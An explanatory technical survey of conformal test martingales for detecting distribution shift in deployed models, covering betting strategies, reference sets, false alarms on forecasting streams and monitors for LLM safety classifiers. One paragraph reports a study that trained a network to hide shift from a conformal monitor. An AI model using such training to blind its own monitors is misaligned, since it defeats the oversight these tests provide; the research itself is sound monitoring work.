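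In a second experiment, attackers painted black lines on the road to mislead a self-driving controller. Both scores came from networks trained on just 506 images, and the monitor detected the attack in all 105 drives. Of those drives, 69 ended in a crash, so about a third of the alarms were for attacks that caused no crash.

The one-class score took about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 19 milliseconds per frame with five random reconstructions and 75 with twenty. Twenty reconstructions take too long for a braking system that receives a frame every 50 milliseconds.

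The low false-alarm counts are experimental results and do not follow from the theory. Cai and Koutsoukos set the alarm thresholds by searching for values that gave short delays. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values from the one-class score may be neither independent nor uniform. They argue that the autoencoder's p-values are valid because the reconstructions of a frame are exchangeable. But those reconstructions all depend on the same frame, so if it is slightly unusual, they all fit badly and the bets count the same evidence many times. During one normal drive, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder rebuilt poorly pushed the statistic up until the car had passed it.

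An isolation forest is a one-class method for tables of numbers that needs less computation. It splits the data at random and scores an input by how few splits separate it from the rest. Hennhöfer and colleagues ran one on a stream of 2,000 sensor readings from the space shuttle, in which the share of anomalies rose steadily from 0% to 100% after the 1,000th reading. The p-values were roughly uniform for the first 1,000 readings and clearly non-uniform after that.

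**Classifier entropy.** The entropy is 0 when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. A simpler variant uses only the largest class probability. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a detector that uses such a summary but no martingale. It checks whether the share of recent images above each of ten confidence thresholds has dropped below a precomputed bound. With such a summary, the detector needed about 100,000 times less computation than the best competing method, which compares recent images with the whole reference sample each time.

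Entropy does not show which class the classifier chose, and it can be very low for an image unlike any in the training data. If some classes are harder to recognize than others, a new mix of classes also changes the entropies, even when the images within each class have not changed. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) lists this sensitivity to label shift as an open problem for its method.

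That method bets on entropies and uses the bets to adapt the classifier. It records the entropies of ordinary unlabelled images. For each new image, it computes the share u of those entropies that are no higher than the new one, and bets with the factor 1 + ε(u − 0.5), where ε lies between −2 and 2 and depends on past results. It then adjusts a small part of the network, the normalization layers, to bring the entropies back to their usual distribution. Bar and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as blur. At the highest severity, adaptation raised the average accuracy of a vision transformer from 51.65% to 67.36%, compared with 64.14% for the best competing method. For a ResNet50, an older type of network, accuracy rose from 31.44% to 38.90%, just above the best competitor's 38.63%. On uncorrupted images, ε stayed near 0 and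 the network hardly changed.

Adaptation conflicts with the condition on scores, because each update to the network changes the rule that produces the entropies. The wealth then measures whether the adapted network's entropies look normal rather than whether the inputs have changed. In Han and colleagues' forecasting experiments, the adaptive model adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, while the frozen original's errors stayed high. An operator who wants both adaptation and shift detection can adapt one copy of the model and compute the scores with a frozen one.

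A second model that predicts the deployed model's error can also supply a label-free score, but training it requires some labelled data.

### Why density models can prefer foreign images

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that deep density models often assign higher probability to images unlike their training data than to images like it. The standard example is a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, which assigns higher densities to photographs of house numbers. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report that when the model is given one image from each collection, it rates the house number as less probable in fewer than 10% of cases, whereas random guessing would do so in 50%.

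They start from an identity published by Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q that of foreign images and p the model:

E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side is positive when familiar images get higher log-densities on average. The KL terms measure how badly the model fits each distribution, and the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. For a good model, KL(P‖p) is close to 0. KL(Q‖p) is large for foreign images, which raises the left side. But if the foreign images are much less varied than the familiar ones, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh KL(Q‖p).

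This can happen even with a perfect model. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose these are independent standard normal values in familiar images, and have the same mean but half the standard deviation in foreign images. For each value, KL(Q‖p) contributes 0.318 and the entropy difference contributes −0.693, which leaves −0.375. The log-density of a whole foreign image is therefore 1,152 higher, on average, than that of a familiar one.

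Yet the model would almost never generate such an image. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with very high density can still have negligible total probability if its volume is small enough. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) show in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* how this happens when data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. They combine the density with an estimate of the number of dimensions around the input, which can identify such regions.

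*Resultant* (2024) lists other proposed explanations, including the reversible architecture of flows and their tendency to learn correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of the content of an image. It also notes that differences in image complexity can't explain failures where both collections are equally complex, and describes the problem as unresolved.

Kim and Yoon's remedy is to add random noise to each image before computing its density. The less an image resembles a stored bank of familiar images, the stronger the noise. This restored the expected ordering across ten pairs of image collections. It worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image, so most of the useful information must come from the comparison with the stored images. That comparison resembles a nearest-neighbour score on embeddings, which an operator could use directly.

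A conformal test can often detect the foreign images without any remedy. With −log p(x) as the score, the house numbers get low scores and therefore large p-values. While the pool still consists of familiar images, the average p-value equals the chance that a familiar image scores higher than a house number, which is above 0.9 here. A gambler who bets on large p-values with e = 1 then multiplies her wealth by more than 1.4 on average at each step. The Simple Jumper always keeps some money in that bet, and Liu and colleagues also split their gambler's money between "up" and "down" assets. By contrast, a common alternative multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p, which increases it only for small p-values and nearly halves it at p = 0.9.

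Betting in both directions does not help when the densities of foreign images are neither high nor low. In the example with normal values, suppose the foreign distribution has a standard deviation of 0.6 and a mean shifted by 0.8. Since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the average log-density stays the same. The log-densities become somewhat less spread out, but the Simple Jumper's straight-line bets are barely sensitive to this change.

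### Blind spots and how to combine scores

Every score reduces an input to one number, so some changes in the inputs leave the score's distribution unchanged. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are 50 years old and half are 70, and the score is the distance between a patient's age and the average of 60. If the clinic then sees only 70-year-olds, every patient still scores 10. A classifier that used to assign 95% probability to "cat" may also now assign 95% to "dog", with no change in the largest class probability.

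Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, deliberately trained a network to hide distribution shift from a label-free conformal test. A robot learned a task from demonstrations in which the colours of the table and the bowl changed slightly after each third of the sequence. The score was the cosine distance from each observation to its nearest neighbour. A conformal martingale based on this score rose sharply after a colour change, both on the raw images and on the embeddings of an ordinarily trained network. Majumdar then trained a network with a penalty on the martingale's wealth, and its embeddings no longer revealed the change. The robot could now cope with very different colours, but a monitor that used the same embeddings would miss them.

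Running several scores side by side reduces the risk of missing a shift. In the clinic, adding age itself as a second score would reveal the change at once. But more scores also mean more chances of a false alarm. Two standard methods account for this.

One way to use several scores at once is to divide the allowed false-alarm probability among them. With five scores and a total of 1%, each martingale gets 0.2% and must reach 500 instead of 100 to raise an alarm. This requires only that each martingale be valid on its own, however strongly the scores depend on one another. The added delay is small for a few scores but grows with their number. If the wealth grows by 45% per step, getting from 100 to 500 takes four or five more observations. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe an established method that tests each of a classifier's output probabilities separately, so with 1,000 classes each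 test must meet a thousandth of the overall error level.

The other way is to average the martingales, as if the gambler had split her first dollar equally among five games. The alarm sounds when the average reaches 100, so the five martingales must total 500. A single martingale at 500 is enough, so averaging never raises the alarm later than an equally divided budget does. Averaging raises the alarm earlier when several scores each provide moderate evidence.

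Averaging has a stricter condition. Each martingale must remain a fair game for a gambler who can see the history of all the martingales being averaged. Ordinary conformal martingales don't guarantee this, because they are fair only to someone who sees nothing but their own p-values. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show the problem with a stream of independent zeros and ones, 30% of them ones. They stopped a conformal martingale as soon as the raw data showed five zeros in a row. A fair game would have left the average wealth at 1, but over 10,000 runs it was 1.39. An alarm based on an average has the same problem, because the decision to stop each martingale depends on p-values from other scores. Even two martingales with the same score can't simply be averaged if they break ties with different random numbers.

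The simplest solution is to combine the scores before ranking them. The operator can, for example, divide each score by its typical size in the training data and use the largest of the five results as a single score. This gives one stream of p-values, and the gambler can split the money among any number of betting strategies on that stream, as the Simple Jumper does with its three accounts. Unusually high values of any score will stand out, though unusually low ones may not.

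Another option is to bet by comparing new scores with a fixed reference set, as Liu and colleagues do. If the inputs are independent and the reference set is representative enough, these bets don't favour the gambler, even if she knows all the past data. Martingales for several scores can therefore be averaged if the reference set is representative for each score.

Choe and Ramdas give a general way to combine martingales that do not meet the condition. An "adjuster" replaces the highest wealth each martingale has reached so far with a smaller number, and the adjusted values can then be averaged safely. One simple adjuster turns a peak of m into √m/2, so five martingales would each have to reach 40,000 to bring the average to 100. For an operator who only needs an alarm from a handful of scores, dividing the error budget requires much less evidence.

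## Should new inputs be compared with the whole past or with a fixed reference set?

The test described so far adds every new score to the pool, because the proof that the p-values are independent requires it. This slows detection after a shift, because shifted scores enter the pool and make later shifted scores look ordinary. A monitor could avoid this by comparing every new score with a fixed reference set, collected while the model worked well. But a fixed set has a sampling error that can cause false alarms, and correcting for that error also has a drawback.

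### How a growing pool absorbs a shift

Suppose the pool holds n scores from before the change, and every later score is larger than all of them. When the m-th post-change score arrives, only the m post-change scores, including itself, can be at least as large. These m scores are exchangeable among themselves, so the newest is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m. The p-value is uniform between 0 and m/(n + m), with mean m/(2(n + m)). The table shows the effect when n = 1,000 and a gambler keeps betting on small p-values with e = −1.

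| Post-change scores (m) | Largest possible p-value | Mean p-value | Average growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.909 | 0.455 | 1.05 |

After about 12,800 shifted observations, the p-values are so close to uniform that the test martingale falls on a typical step, even though the new inputs are still just as far from the pre-shift inputs.

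A shift this extreme would usually trigger an alarm within a few dozen observations, before contamination matters much. Contamination is more of a problem with moderate shifts and small pools. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 reference scores and 300 normal ones, followed by 2,000 scores whose mean was one standard deviation higher. With a growing pool, the average p-value is about 0.24 right after the change and about 0.46 at the end. In their plot, the evidence faded in this way, while p-values computed from the 100 original scores stayed far from 0.5.

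### What a quiet period costs

Late shifts are also hard to detect because of wealth decay, which affects growing and fixed sets alike. The typical loss of about 4.4% per step for the constant bet e = −1, mentioned earlier, comes from the average logarithm of its betting factor, 1.5 − p:

∫₀¹ ln(1.5 − p) dp = 1.5 ln 1.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 − 1 ≈ −0.045

With smaller bets, log-wealth falls by roughly e²/24 per quiet step, so halving the bet cuts the loss to a quarter. After 1,000 quiet steps with e = −1, log-wealth is about −45. If a shift then makes every p-value 0.05, each step adds ln 1.45 ≈ 0.37, and log-wealth takes 122 steps to return to its starting value. If the quiet period is ten times as long, recovery takes ten times as many steps.

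Choosing a better bet doesn't remove the problem. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the betting function is exactly the density of the scores after the change. Even then, the probability that the delay exceeds just under 9% of the quiet period approaches 1 as that period grows.

Hallberg Szabadváry describes a partial remedy that averages five Simple Jumpers with switching rates from 0.0001 to 1. The jumper with rate 1 divides its money equally before every bet, so its gains and losses cancel and its wealth stays at 1. This keeps the average from falling below 1/5. But that fifth can't grow after a shift either, so an alarm still depends on the other four jumpers, which have lost money by then. The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules avoid the problem, but they only bound the mean time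 to a false alarm.

### Why a frozen reference set raises false alarms

Suppose an operator collects 100 reference scores that happen to be slightly high. If the monitor compares every new score with them, the p-values will average perhaps 0.53 instead of 0.5 for as long as it runs. Each p-value on its own is still close to uniform when averaged over all the reference sets the operator might have drawn. But the p-values all share the same error, so they are not independent, and a gambler can learn the error and bet on it.

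For a given reference set, the long-run average p-value behaves like the mean of n uniform random numbers, which has a standard deviation of 1/√(12n), or 0.029 for n = 100 and 0.009 for n = 1,000. If the average differs from 1/2 by one standard deviation, a gambler who has found the best bet gains about 1/(2n) of log-wealth per step and reaches a wealth of 100 after about 9.2n steps. That is about 920 observations with 100 reference scores and 9,200 with 1,000, so a larger reference set delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it.

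Shaer and colleagues confirmed this on simulated streams without a shift. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the frozen version exceeded the limit even with large reference sets. A growing pool doesn't have this problem, because each new score also helps correct the pool.

### A bet that pays for the sampling error

Shaer and colleagues keep the fixed set and charge the gambler for its possible error. Their conditional conformal martingale works as follows.

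1. Compute p̂, the share of reference scores no larger than the new score. This is the empirical distribution function of the reference set. A large p̂ means an unusually large score, the reverse of the p-values used so far, but the gambler can bet in either direction.
2. Compute a band width ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the empirical distribution function lies within ε of the true one everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ.
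3. Choose a bet e between −1 and 1 from past results, and multiply the wealth by 1 + C(e(p̂ − 0.5) − |e|ε). The constant C = 1/(0.5 + ε) keeps this factor between 0 and 2.

If the band holds and there is no shift, the average of p̂ differs from 0.5 by at most ε. The penalty |e|ε cancels any profit the gambler could make from that difference, so the game is fair or unfavourable to her and Ville's inequality still applies.

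The penalty also limits what the test can detect. Let Δ be the distance of the average p̂ from 0.5 after the shift, minus the average penalty ε. If Δ is positive, Shaer and colleagues prove that the test eventually raises an alarm with probability 1, and that the expected delay for a shift at the first observation is at most of order (1/Δ²) ln(1/(αΔ)), where α is the allowed false-alarm probability. If Δ is zero or negative, no constant bet has a positive expected gain. The table gives the band for δ = 0.1. Its last column gives the smallest detectable shift in the mean of normally distributed scores, for a reference set with no sampling error.

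| Reference scores (n) | Band width ε | Smallest detectable shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 0.019 | 0.07 |

Halving the band takes four times as many reference scores. The test cannot detect a change in the spread of the scores that leaves the average p̂ at 0.5, at any n, because its bets are linear in p̂, as in the Simple Jumper.

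The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the operator draws a reference set for which the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Liu and colleagues combine α and δ into a single bound on the overall chance of a false alarm, α + (1 − α)δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 14.5%, much weaker than the 5% that a growing pool guarantees at the same threshold. An operator who wants an overall limit of 1% could set both α and δ to 0.005, but this would raise the alarm threshold to 200 and widen the band for 1,000 reference scores from 0.039 to 0.055.

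False alarms have been far rarer in practice than the bound allows. Liu and colleagues ran the test on 100 simulated streams of 4,500 scores for each of eleven reference sizes between 10 and 5,000, and at every size it raised a false alarm on at most 1% of the streams. One reason is that the band covers errors anywhere in the distribution, while a straight-line bet is affected only by an error in the mean. At n = 1,000, a penalty of about 0.015 would cover the error in the mean with the same 90% probability, so the penalty could in principle be less than half as large without weakening the guarantee.

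The method also needs scores without ties. A score with the same value for every input would give p̂ = 1 at every step and quickly trigger a false alarm. Adding a tiny random number to every score, including the reference scores, would fix this.

Shaer and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. The score was the entropy of a vision transformer's class probabilities. The reference set came from clean images, and the stream consisted entirely of images with one of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity. With about 500 or more reference images, the conditional martingale detected the shift faster than the growing pool. With only 100, the wide band cancelled the advantage, and 9 of the conditional martingale's 150 runs ended without an alarm after 37,500 images, compared with 4 for the growing pool. The advantage was largest for blur and weather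 effects and smallest for a group of subtler digital corruptions.

These image streams were corrupted from the start, so they don't show how much a quiet period before the shift hurts the method. The method chooses e with a learning rule called the online Newton step. The rule's guarantee is relative to the best constant bet in hindsight, and even that bet does badly when a long quiet period precedes the shift. Shaer and colleagues limit the losses by setting e to 0 whenever the rule gives a bet smaller than 0.1. In their simulations, this cut-off worked better than none, and better than 0.2, which ignored too much early evidence. But the best cut-off probably depends on the length of the quiet period, which nobody knows in advance.

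### Restarting at every observation

Liu and colleagues keep the fixed reference set and the penalty but replace the learning rule. They treat the gambler as an investor with three assets. Cash keeps its value, the "up" asset has the return of the bet e = 1, penalty included, and the "down" asset has the return of e = −1. Every possible bet is a way of dividing money among the three. For example, e = 0.3 means 70% in cash and 30% in the up asset.

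This lets them borrow an algorithm from finance, Thomas Cover's universal portfolio (1991). It spreads money over all fixed divisions among the assets and lets the successful ones grow, with no step size or cut-off to choose. After k steps, its wealth is at least 1/(2k + 1) of what the best fixed division would have earned, whatever the returns were.

To handle an unknown shift time, they open a new account at every observation. Each account holds cash until it opens and then runs its own universal portfolio. The accounts share a single starting dollar, and the one that opens at observation s receives

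π(s) = ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

These shares add up to 1. The first account gets 37 cents and the second 13 cents, while the 1,001st gets only about 1/69,000 of a dollar. But that account has lost nothing during the quiet period, and at 45% growth per step it makes up a factor of 69,000 in about 30 steps. The table shows how many steps this method and a constant bet of e = −1 each need to reach 100, assuming that either one grows by 45% per step after the shift.

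| Observations before the shift | Constant bet | Account opened right after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 1,230 | 51 |
| 100,000 | 12,185 | 58 |

Learning the right division among the assets would add about a dozen steps to the last column.

Opening an account only moves money out of the cash reserve, so when there is no shift, the total is still not expected to grow at any step. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule instead adds a new dollar at every step.

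Liu and colleagues prove that the expected delay after t₀ quiet observations grows only with ln t₀ if Δ is positive. Their bound is far too loose to predict actual delays. For 1,000 reference scores and a one-standard-deviation shift after 4,000 quiet observations, the bound is about 15,700 observations, whereas the measured median delay was 54.

They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. Suppose the period between observations t and 2t is divided into windows of d observations. The windows' false-alarm probabilities add up to at most α, so at least one of the t/d windows has a false-alarm probability of at most αd/t. To detect a shift at the start of that window before the window ends, the detector needs evidence that would be this unlikely without a shift, and the amount needed grows with the logarithm of t/(αd).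 This holds even for a detector that knows the distributions before and after the shift exactly.

They inserted clean images before the corrupted ones in the ImageNet-C experiment to measure the effect of a quiet period. The table gives median delays over 15 corruptions and 10 random orderings.

| Reference images | Clean images before the shift | Restarting portfolio | Conditional martingale | Growing pool |
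|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 83 | 93 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90.5 | 130.5 | 80.5 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 114.5 | 388 | 250.5 |

The gaps in the rows without clean images are mostly an artefact, because the two older methods don't bet during a warm-up of about 50 images. After 8,000 clean images, the restarting portfolio was 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as the conditional martingale, depending on the reference size. In simulations with 4,000 quiet observations, it was 2.0 to 4.2 times as fast, with the smallest gains for gradual drifts.

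With 100 reference images, the growing pool detected shifts fastest when they came after 1,000 clean images, because by then it contained 1,100 clean scores. It also detected every shift within 2,000 images, whereas the restarting portfolio missed 8% of them. Most of the misses probably came from mild corruptions such as brightness, whose effect on the scores was smaller than the band.

The results also suggest that detection was slow mainly because the learning rule had settled on bets near 0 and took a long time to move away from them, not because of contamination. After 4,000 quiet observations, the growing pool took a median of 227 observations to detect a simulated shift of one standard deviation. The conditional martingale, which uses a fixed set, took 216 with the same learning rule. Switching to a fixed set therefore shortened the median delay by 11 observations, and replacing the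 learning rule shortened it by another 162. Lost wealth was not the main cause either, since every method's wealth was still close to its starting value when the shift came.

The restarting portfolio needs much more computation than the Simple Jumper. A direct implementation takes time proportional to the cube of the stream's length. Liu and colleagues found a faster algorithm that processed 12,000 observations in 43 seconds on one processor core, but it used 7.8 GiB of memory. They estimate that a machine with 32 GiB could handle roughly 20,000 observations. A health system that scores millions of patients a week could use the method only on a sample or on summaries of its scores.

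### Restarts with a growing pool

If restarting matters more than the reference set, a growing pool with restarts should also work well. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that it does when the change comes late. Their test also splits one unit of starting wealth among martingales that start at every observation, but it bets on ordinary conformal p-values, so it needs no band or penalty.

Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is the average log-evidence of the change that each post-change observation gives someone who knows both distributions. For a change after T observations, the delay is about (ln T)/D when T is large, and no test with the same false-alarm guarantee can improve on this leading term. If the mean of normally distributed scores rises by one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so after 10,000 pre-change observations the leading term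 is about 18 observations. Real delays would be longer, because the formula leaves out the alarm threshold and the extra observations needed to learn what the change looks like.

Contamination doesn't spoil this result because shifted scores are still a small share of the pool soon after a late change. For example, 50 shifted scores added to 10,000 normal ones make up only about 0.5% of it.

To reach the optimal rate when both distributions are unknown, the test has to estimate which p-values have become more common. It divides the stream into short blocks and fits a histogram to the p-values in each one. In the next block, it uses that histogram to reorder the ranks so that the most over-represented ones are highest. It can therefore also respond to changes in spread, which straight-line bets miss. Like the bets, the histogram may use earlier p-values but not the raw observations.

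The published simulations test a simpler version with a fixed score, so they don't show how well the learning works in practice. The new method's detection delays were up to about 350 times shorter than those of an ordinary conformal martingale, but the comparison favours it because both tests bet aggressively. Both multiply wealth by 0.15 × p^(−0.85), which loses about 65% of it on a typical step without a shift. The Simple Jumper loses about 0.4% on such a step, so restarting would probably improve on it by much less.

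Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove a limit for early changes. If only a fixed number of observations come before the change, no test that limits false alarms for every possible distribution is certain to detect every change, however long it runs. A stream with 100 old observations followed by new ones differs from a stream of only new ones in just its first 100 entries, and the test must usually raise no alarm on the second stream. Later observations give more information about the new distribution but none about the old one. A fixed reference set has the same limit because it is also a finite sample from the old distribution. In that case, the limit appears as the band, within which small shifts go undetected however long the monitor runs.

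### How the guarantees compare

| Test | Hypothesis of no shift | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Proven delay after a long quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing pool, no restarts | Scores are exchangeable | At most α | Can grow in proportion to the quiet period |
| Growing pool with restarts (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas) | Scores are exchangeable | At most α | About (ln T)/D for large T |
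| Fixed set with a learned bet (Shaer and colleagues) | Scores are independent draws from the reference distribution | At most α + (1 − α)δ | No bound, except for a shift at the start |
| Fixed set with restarts (Liu and colleagues) | Scores are independent draws from the reference distribution | At most α + (1 − α)δ | Grows with ln t₀ if Δ is positive |

Restarting is worthwhile with either kind of reference set, if the operator has enough computing power. The choice of set then depends mainly on how many representative scores are available at the start. With a hundred or so, a growing pool is safer, because it needs no penalty and becomes more precise during a quiet period. With a thousand or more, the penalty for a fixed set is small, and the set has the advantage that its evidence doesn't fade. This matters most for slow drifts, which a growing pool partly absorbs before they are large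 enough to detect. But on a stream that is never exchangeable, such as a seasonal one, a fixed set also keeps adding evidence of a shift for as long as a harmless difference lasts.

An operator who can't decide could run both tests and divide the allowed false-alarm probability between them, as with several scores.

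## How often do such tests raise false alarms on real streams?

The false-alarm limits described so far, such as Vovk and colleagues' 1% limit for a threshold of 100, apply only to streams that satisfy the hypothesis of no shift. But operators also call an alarm false when the service is running normally and its inputs merely follow a daily rhythm or arrive in bursts. No theorem limits how often these nuisance alarms happen, because such streams are not exchangeable.

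Dependence between observations can break exchangeability even if the distribution never changes. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) simulated streams of zeros and ones in which every observation had an overall 50% chance of being a one. In one stream, the chance of a one was 60% after a one and 40% after a zero. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, built martingales to detect this kind of dependence. The Simple Jumper isn't guaranteed to detect it, and did worse than the pairwise method in three of the four simulated cases. So whether a monitor raises an alarm on a normal but dependent stream depends on how it bets as well as on the stream.

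### A daily cycle and a burst

Suppose a service's daytime requests all score between 1 and 2, its night-time requests all score between 0 and 1, and this never changes. The calibration set holds 10,000 scores from several whole days, half of them from the daytime. A new daytime score then gets a p-value between 0 and 0.5, and a night-time score gets one between 0.5 and 1. Over a whole day the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of them would show no sign of a shift, even though the small ones all arrive during the day and the large ones all arrive at night.

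If the Simple Jumper starts in the morning, its wealth typically passes 100 after about 27 requests. In the evening, nearly all the wealth is in the account that bets on small p-values, so the total falls to about a sixth of its peak over the next nine requests. By then the account that bets on large p-values has grown enough to drive the total back up, and it returns to its peak after about 21 night-time requests. With 1,000 requests per half-day, the wealth keeps growing for as long as the monitor runs.

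With only one request per hour, night turns to day before the test has moved enough money between its bets, and its wealth slowly shrinks as it would on an exchangeable stream. By a rough calculation, the test starts to profit from the cycle at about 20 requests per half-day. So the same daily rhythm sets off the monitor on a busy stream but not on a slow one.

A burst of near-duplicates can have the same effect within seconds. Suppose a client's software keeps resending a request whose score is higher than 95% of the pool. One request in twenty is at least this unusual, so a single copy is unremarkable. But every copy gets a p-value of about 0.05, and as before, 16 of those in a row are enough to raise the Simple Jumper's value from 1 to over 100.

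### Five forecasting streams

In the case study *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (August 2026), Han and Qu counted the alarms on five public streams of measurements. At each step, a pretrained model forecast the next 96 values, and a filter corrected the forecast using earlier errors. The score was the sum of the 96 squared errors, each scaled by the size of error that the filter expected. Because this score depends on the true values, the monitor is a label martingale. The main experiment revealed all 96 true values at once, which no real deployment could do.

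The monitor ranked each score against the previous 250. It raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20, which corresponds to a 5% false-alarm limit, and then reset the wealth to 1. Han and Qu did 135 runs that covered three versions of the system, three forecasting models and three random seeds. If the 5% limit had applied, they would have expected at most about 7 runs with an alarm. All 135 runs had alarms, with between 18 and 1,340 in each. The table gives the counts for the complete version of the monitor.

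| Stream | Interval | Steps | Alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer, ETTh2 | 1 hour | 12,922 | 18–35 |
| Power transformer, ETTm1 | 15 minutes | 52,117 | 146–176 |
| Weather | 10 minutes | 39,378 | 115–277 |
| Electricity use | 1 hour | 19,584 | 36–56 |
| Road traffic | 1 hour | 13,014 | 22–33 |

Six of the nine weather runs ended early because the forecasts diverged. Han and Qu call these streams "clean", meaning only that they had not corrupted the data, so some alarms may reflect real changes. The 135 runs replay only five recordings, so they are much weaker evidence than 135 separate streams would be.

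Han and Qu, and then Han and colleagues in their follow-up study, ruled out several explanations:

- A faulty implementation. On independent synthetic scores, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.
- The sliding window and the resets. With a growing pool and no resets, the wealth still reached 20 in all 180 replayed runs.
- A threshold that was too low. In 90 of these runs, the follow-up also tried a threshold of one million, and the wealth reached it every time.
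- The filter's learning. The drifting noise estimate described earlier explains the alarms on synthetic streams, but freezing it on the real streams left alarms in all 45 runs. The errors of the uncorrected forecasting models also triggered alarms in all 45 runs.
- The alarm rule. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000. At 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule raised a median of 320 alarms per run, where about 1 to 5 would be expected without a shift.

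One cause was overlap between consecutive scores, which shared 95 of their 96 true values, so one large error raised 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues isolated this effect by simulating forecasts that were perfect apart from random noise. The wealth reached 20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when overlapping forecasts shared their noise, as they do in reality, even though each individual score had the same distribution in both simulations.

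Forecast errors also persist from one step to the next, so overlap was not the only cause of the false alarms. When Han and colleagues removed the shared values by scoring each of the 96 forecast steps separately, 6,319 of the 8,640 resulting score streams still reached the threshold. The electricity scores also had a weekly cycle, with a correlation of 0.29 between scores 168 hours apart.

These alarms worsened the forecasts because each one made the filter adapt more aggressively. On the weather stream, repeated alarms raised one model's final error from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1, and the forecasts based on the other two models diverged.

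If the score function is frozen, input scores avoid the problems caused by the filter's noise estimate, but overlap, persistence and cycles still affect them. These forecasting models take a window of the last 96 values as input, so consecutive inputs overlap as much as consecutive labels do. Han and colleagues also ran an input martingale, which summarized each window in twelve numbers and scored it by a nearest-neighbour distance. It reached 20 in all 180 runs, after a median of 44 steps. These inputs do not depend on the forecasting model, so the 180 runs again represent only five streams. On three of them, a classifier could tell the calibration windows from later ones almost perfectly, so real change probably also contributed to the alarms.

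### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers screen the prompts that users send to a language model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared two monitors on four such classifiers. The monitored score was the classifier's estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe, which requires no labels.

The first monitor, a windowed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the last 100 or 200 scores and that of a fixed reference set. Leong set the alarm threshold near the highest value the test reached on 50 streams without a shift. On control streams of 500 harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate was 2.0% for the best classifier and 9.5% for the worst.

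The second monitor, a scan martingale, ranks each score against 500 fixed reference scores to get a p-value, p, and multiplies the wealth of each active martingale by 0.3 × p^(−0.7). A new martingale starts at every step, the latest 50 stay active, and the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth of any of them reaches 1,000. The measured false-alarm rates were between 0.0% and 1.0%, with the same settings for all four classifiers.

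These rates do not show that the scan martingale is that much safer. Leong drew the scan martingale's test streams from the same 500 scores used as its reference set, so the reference set had no sampling error. The control prompts for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test came from a separate pool, although that pool also supplied the streams used to set the threshold. Bursts also set off the scan martingale easily. The most extreme score possible multiplies its wealth by about 14, so three copies of such a prompt in a row would trigger an alarm.

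Ville's inequality would limit false alarms for each martingale only if its p-values remained valid given all the earlier ones, and Leong acknowledges that this is not proved for a reference set that is used repeatedly. Even if it were, the bound would cover only 50 steps, and the test streams were much longer. The windowed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also has no guarantee for an unlimited run. Its threshold controls false alarms only on streams like those used to set it.

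In a further experiment with different traffic, Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, code and creative writing, and scored them with one of the classifiers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. The classifier rated 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed these before the test, so the rate on unfiltered traffic might well be higher. Leong did not measure the scan martingale, and two runs with CUSUM gave contradictory results that Leong could not reconcile.

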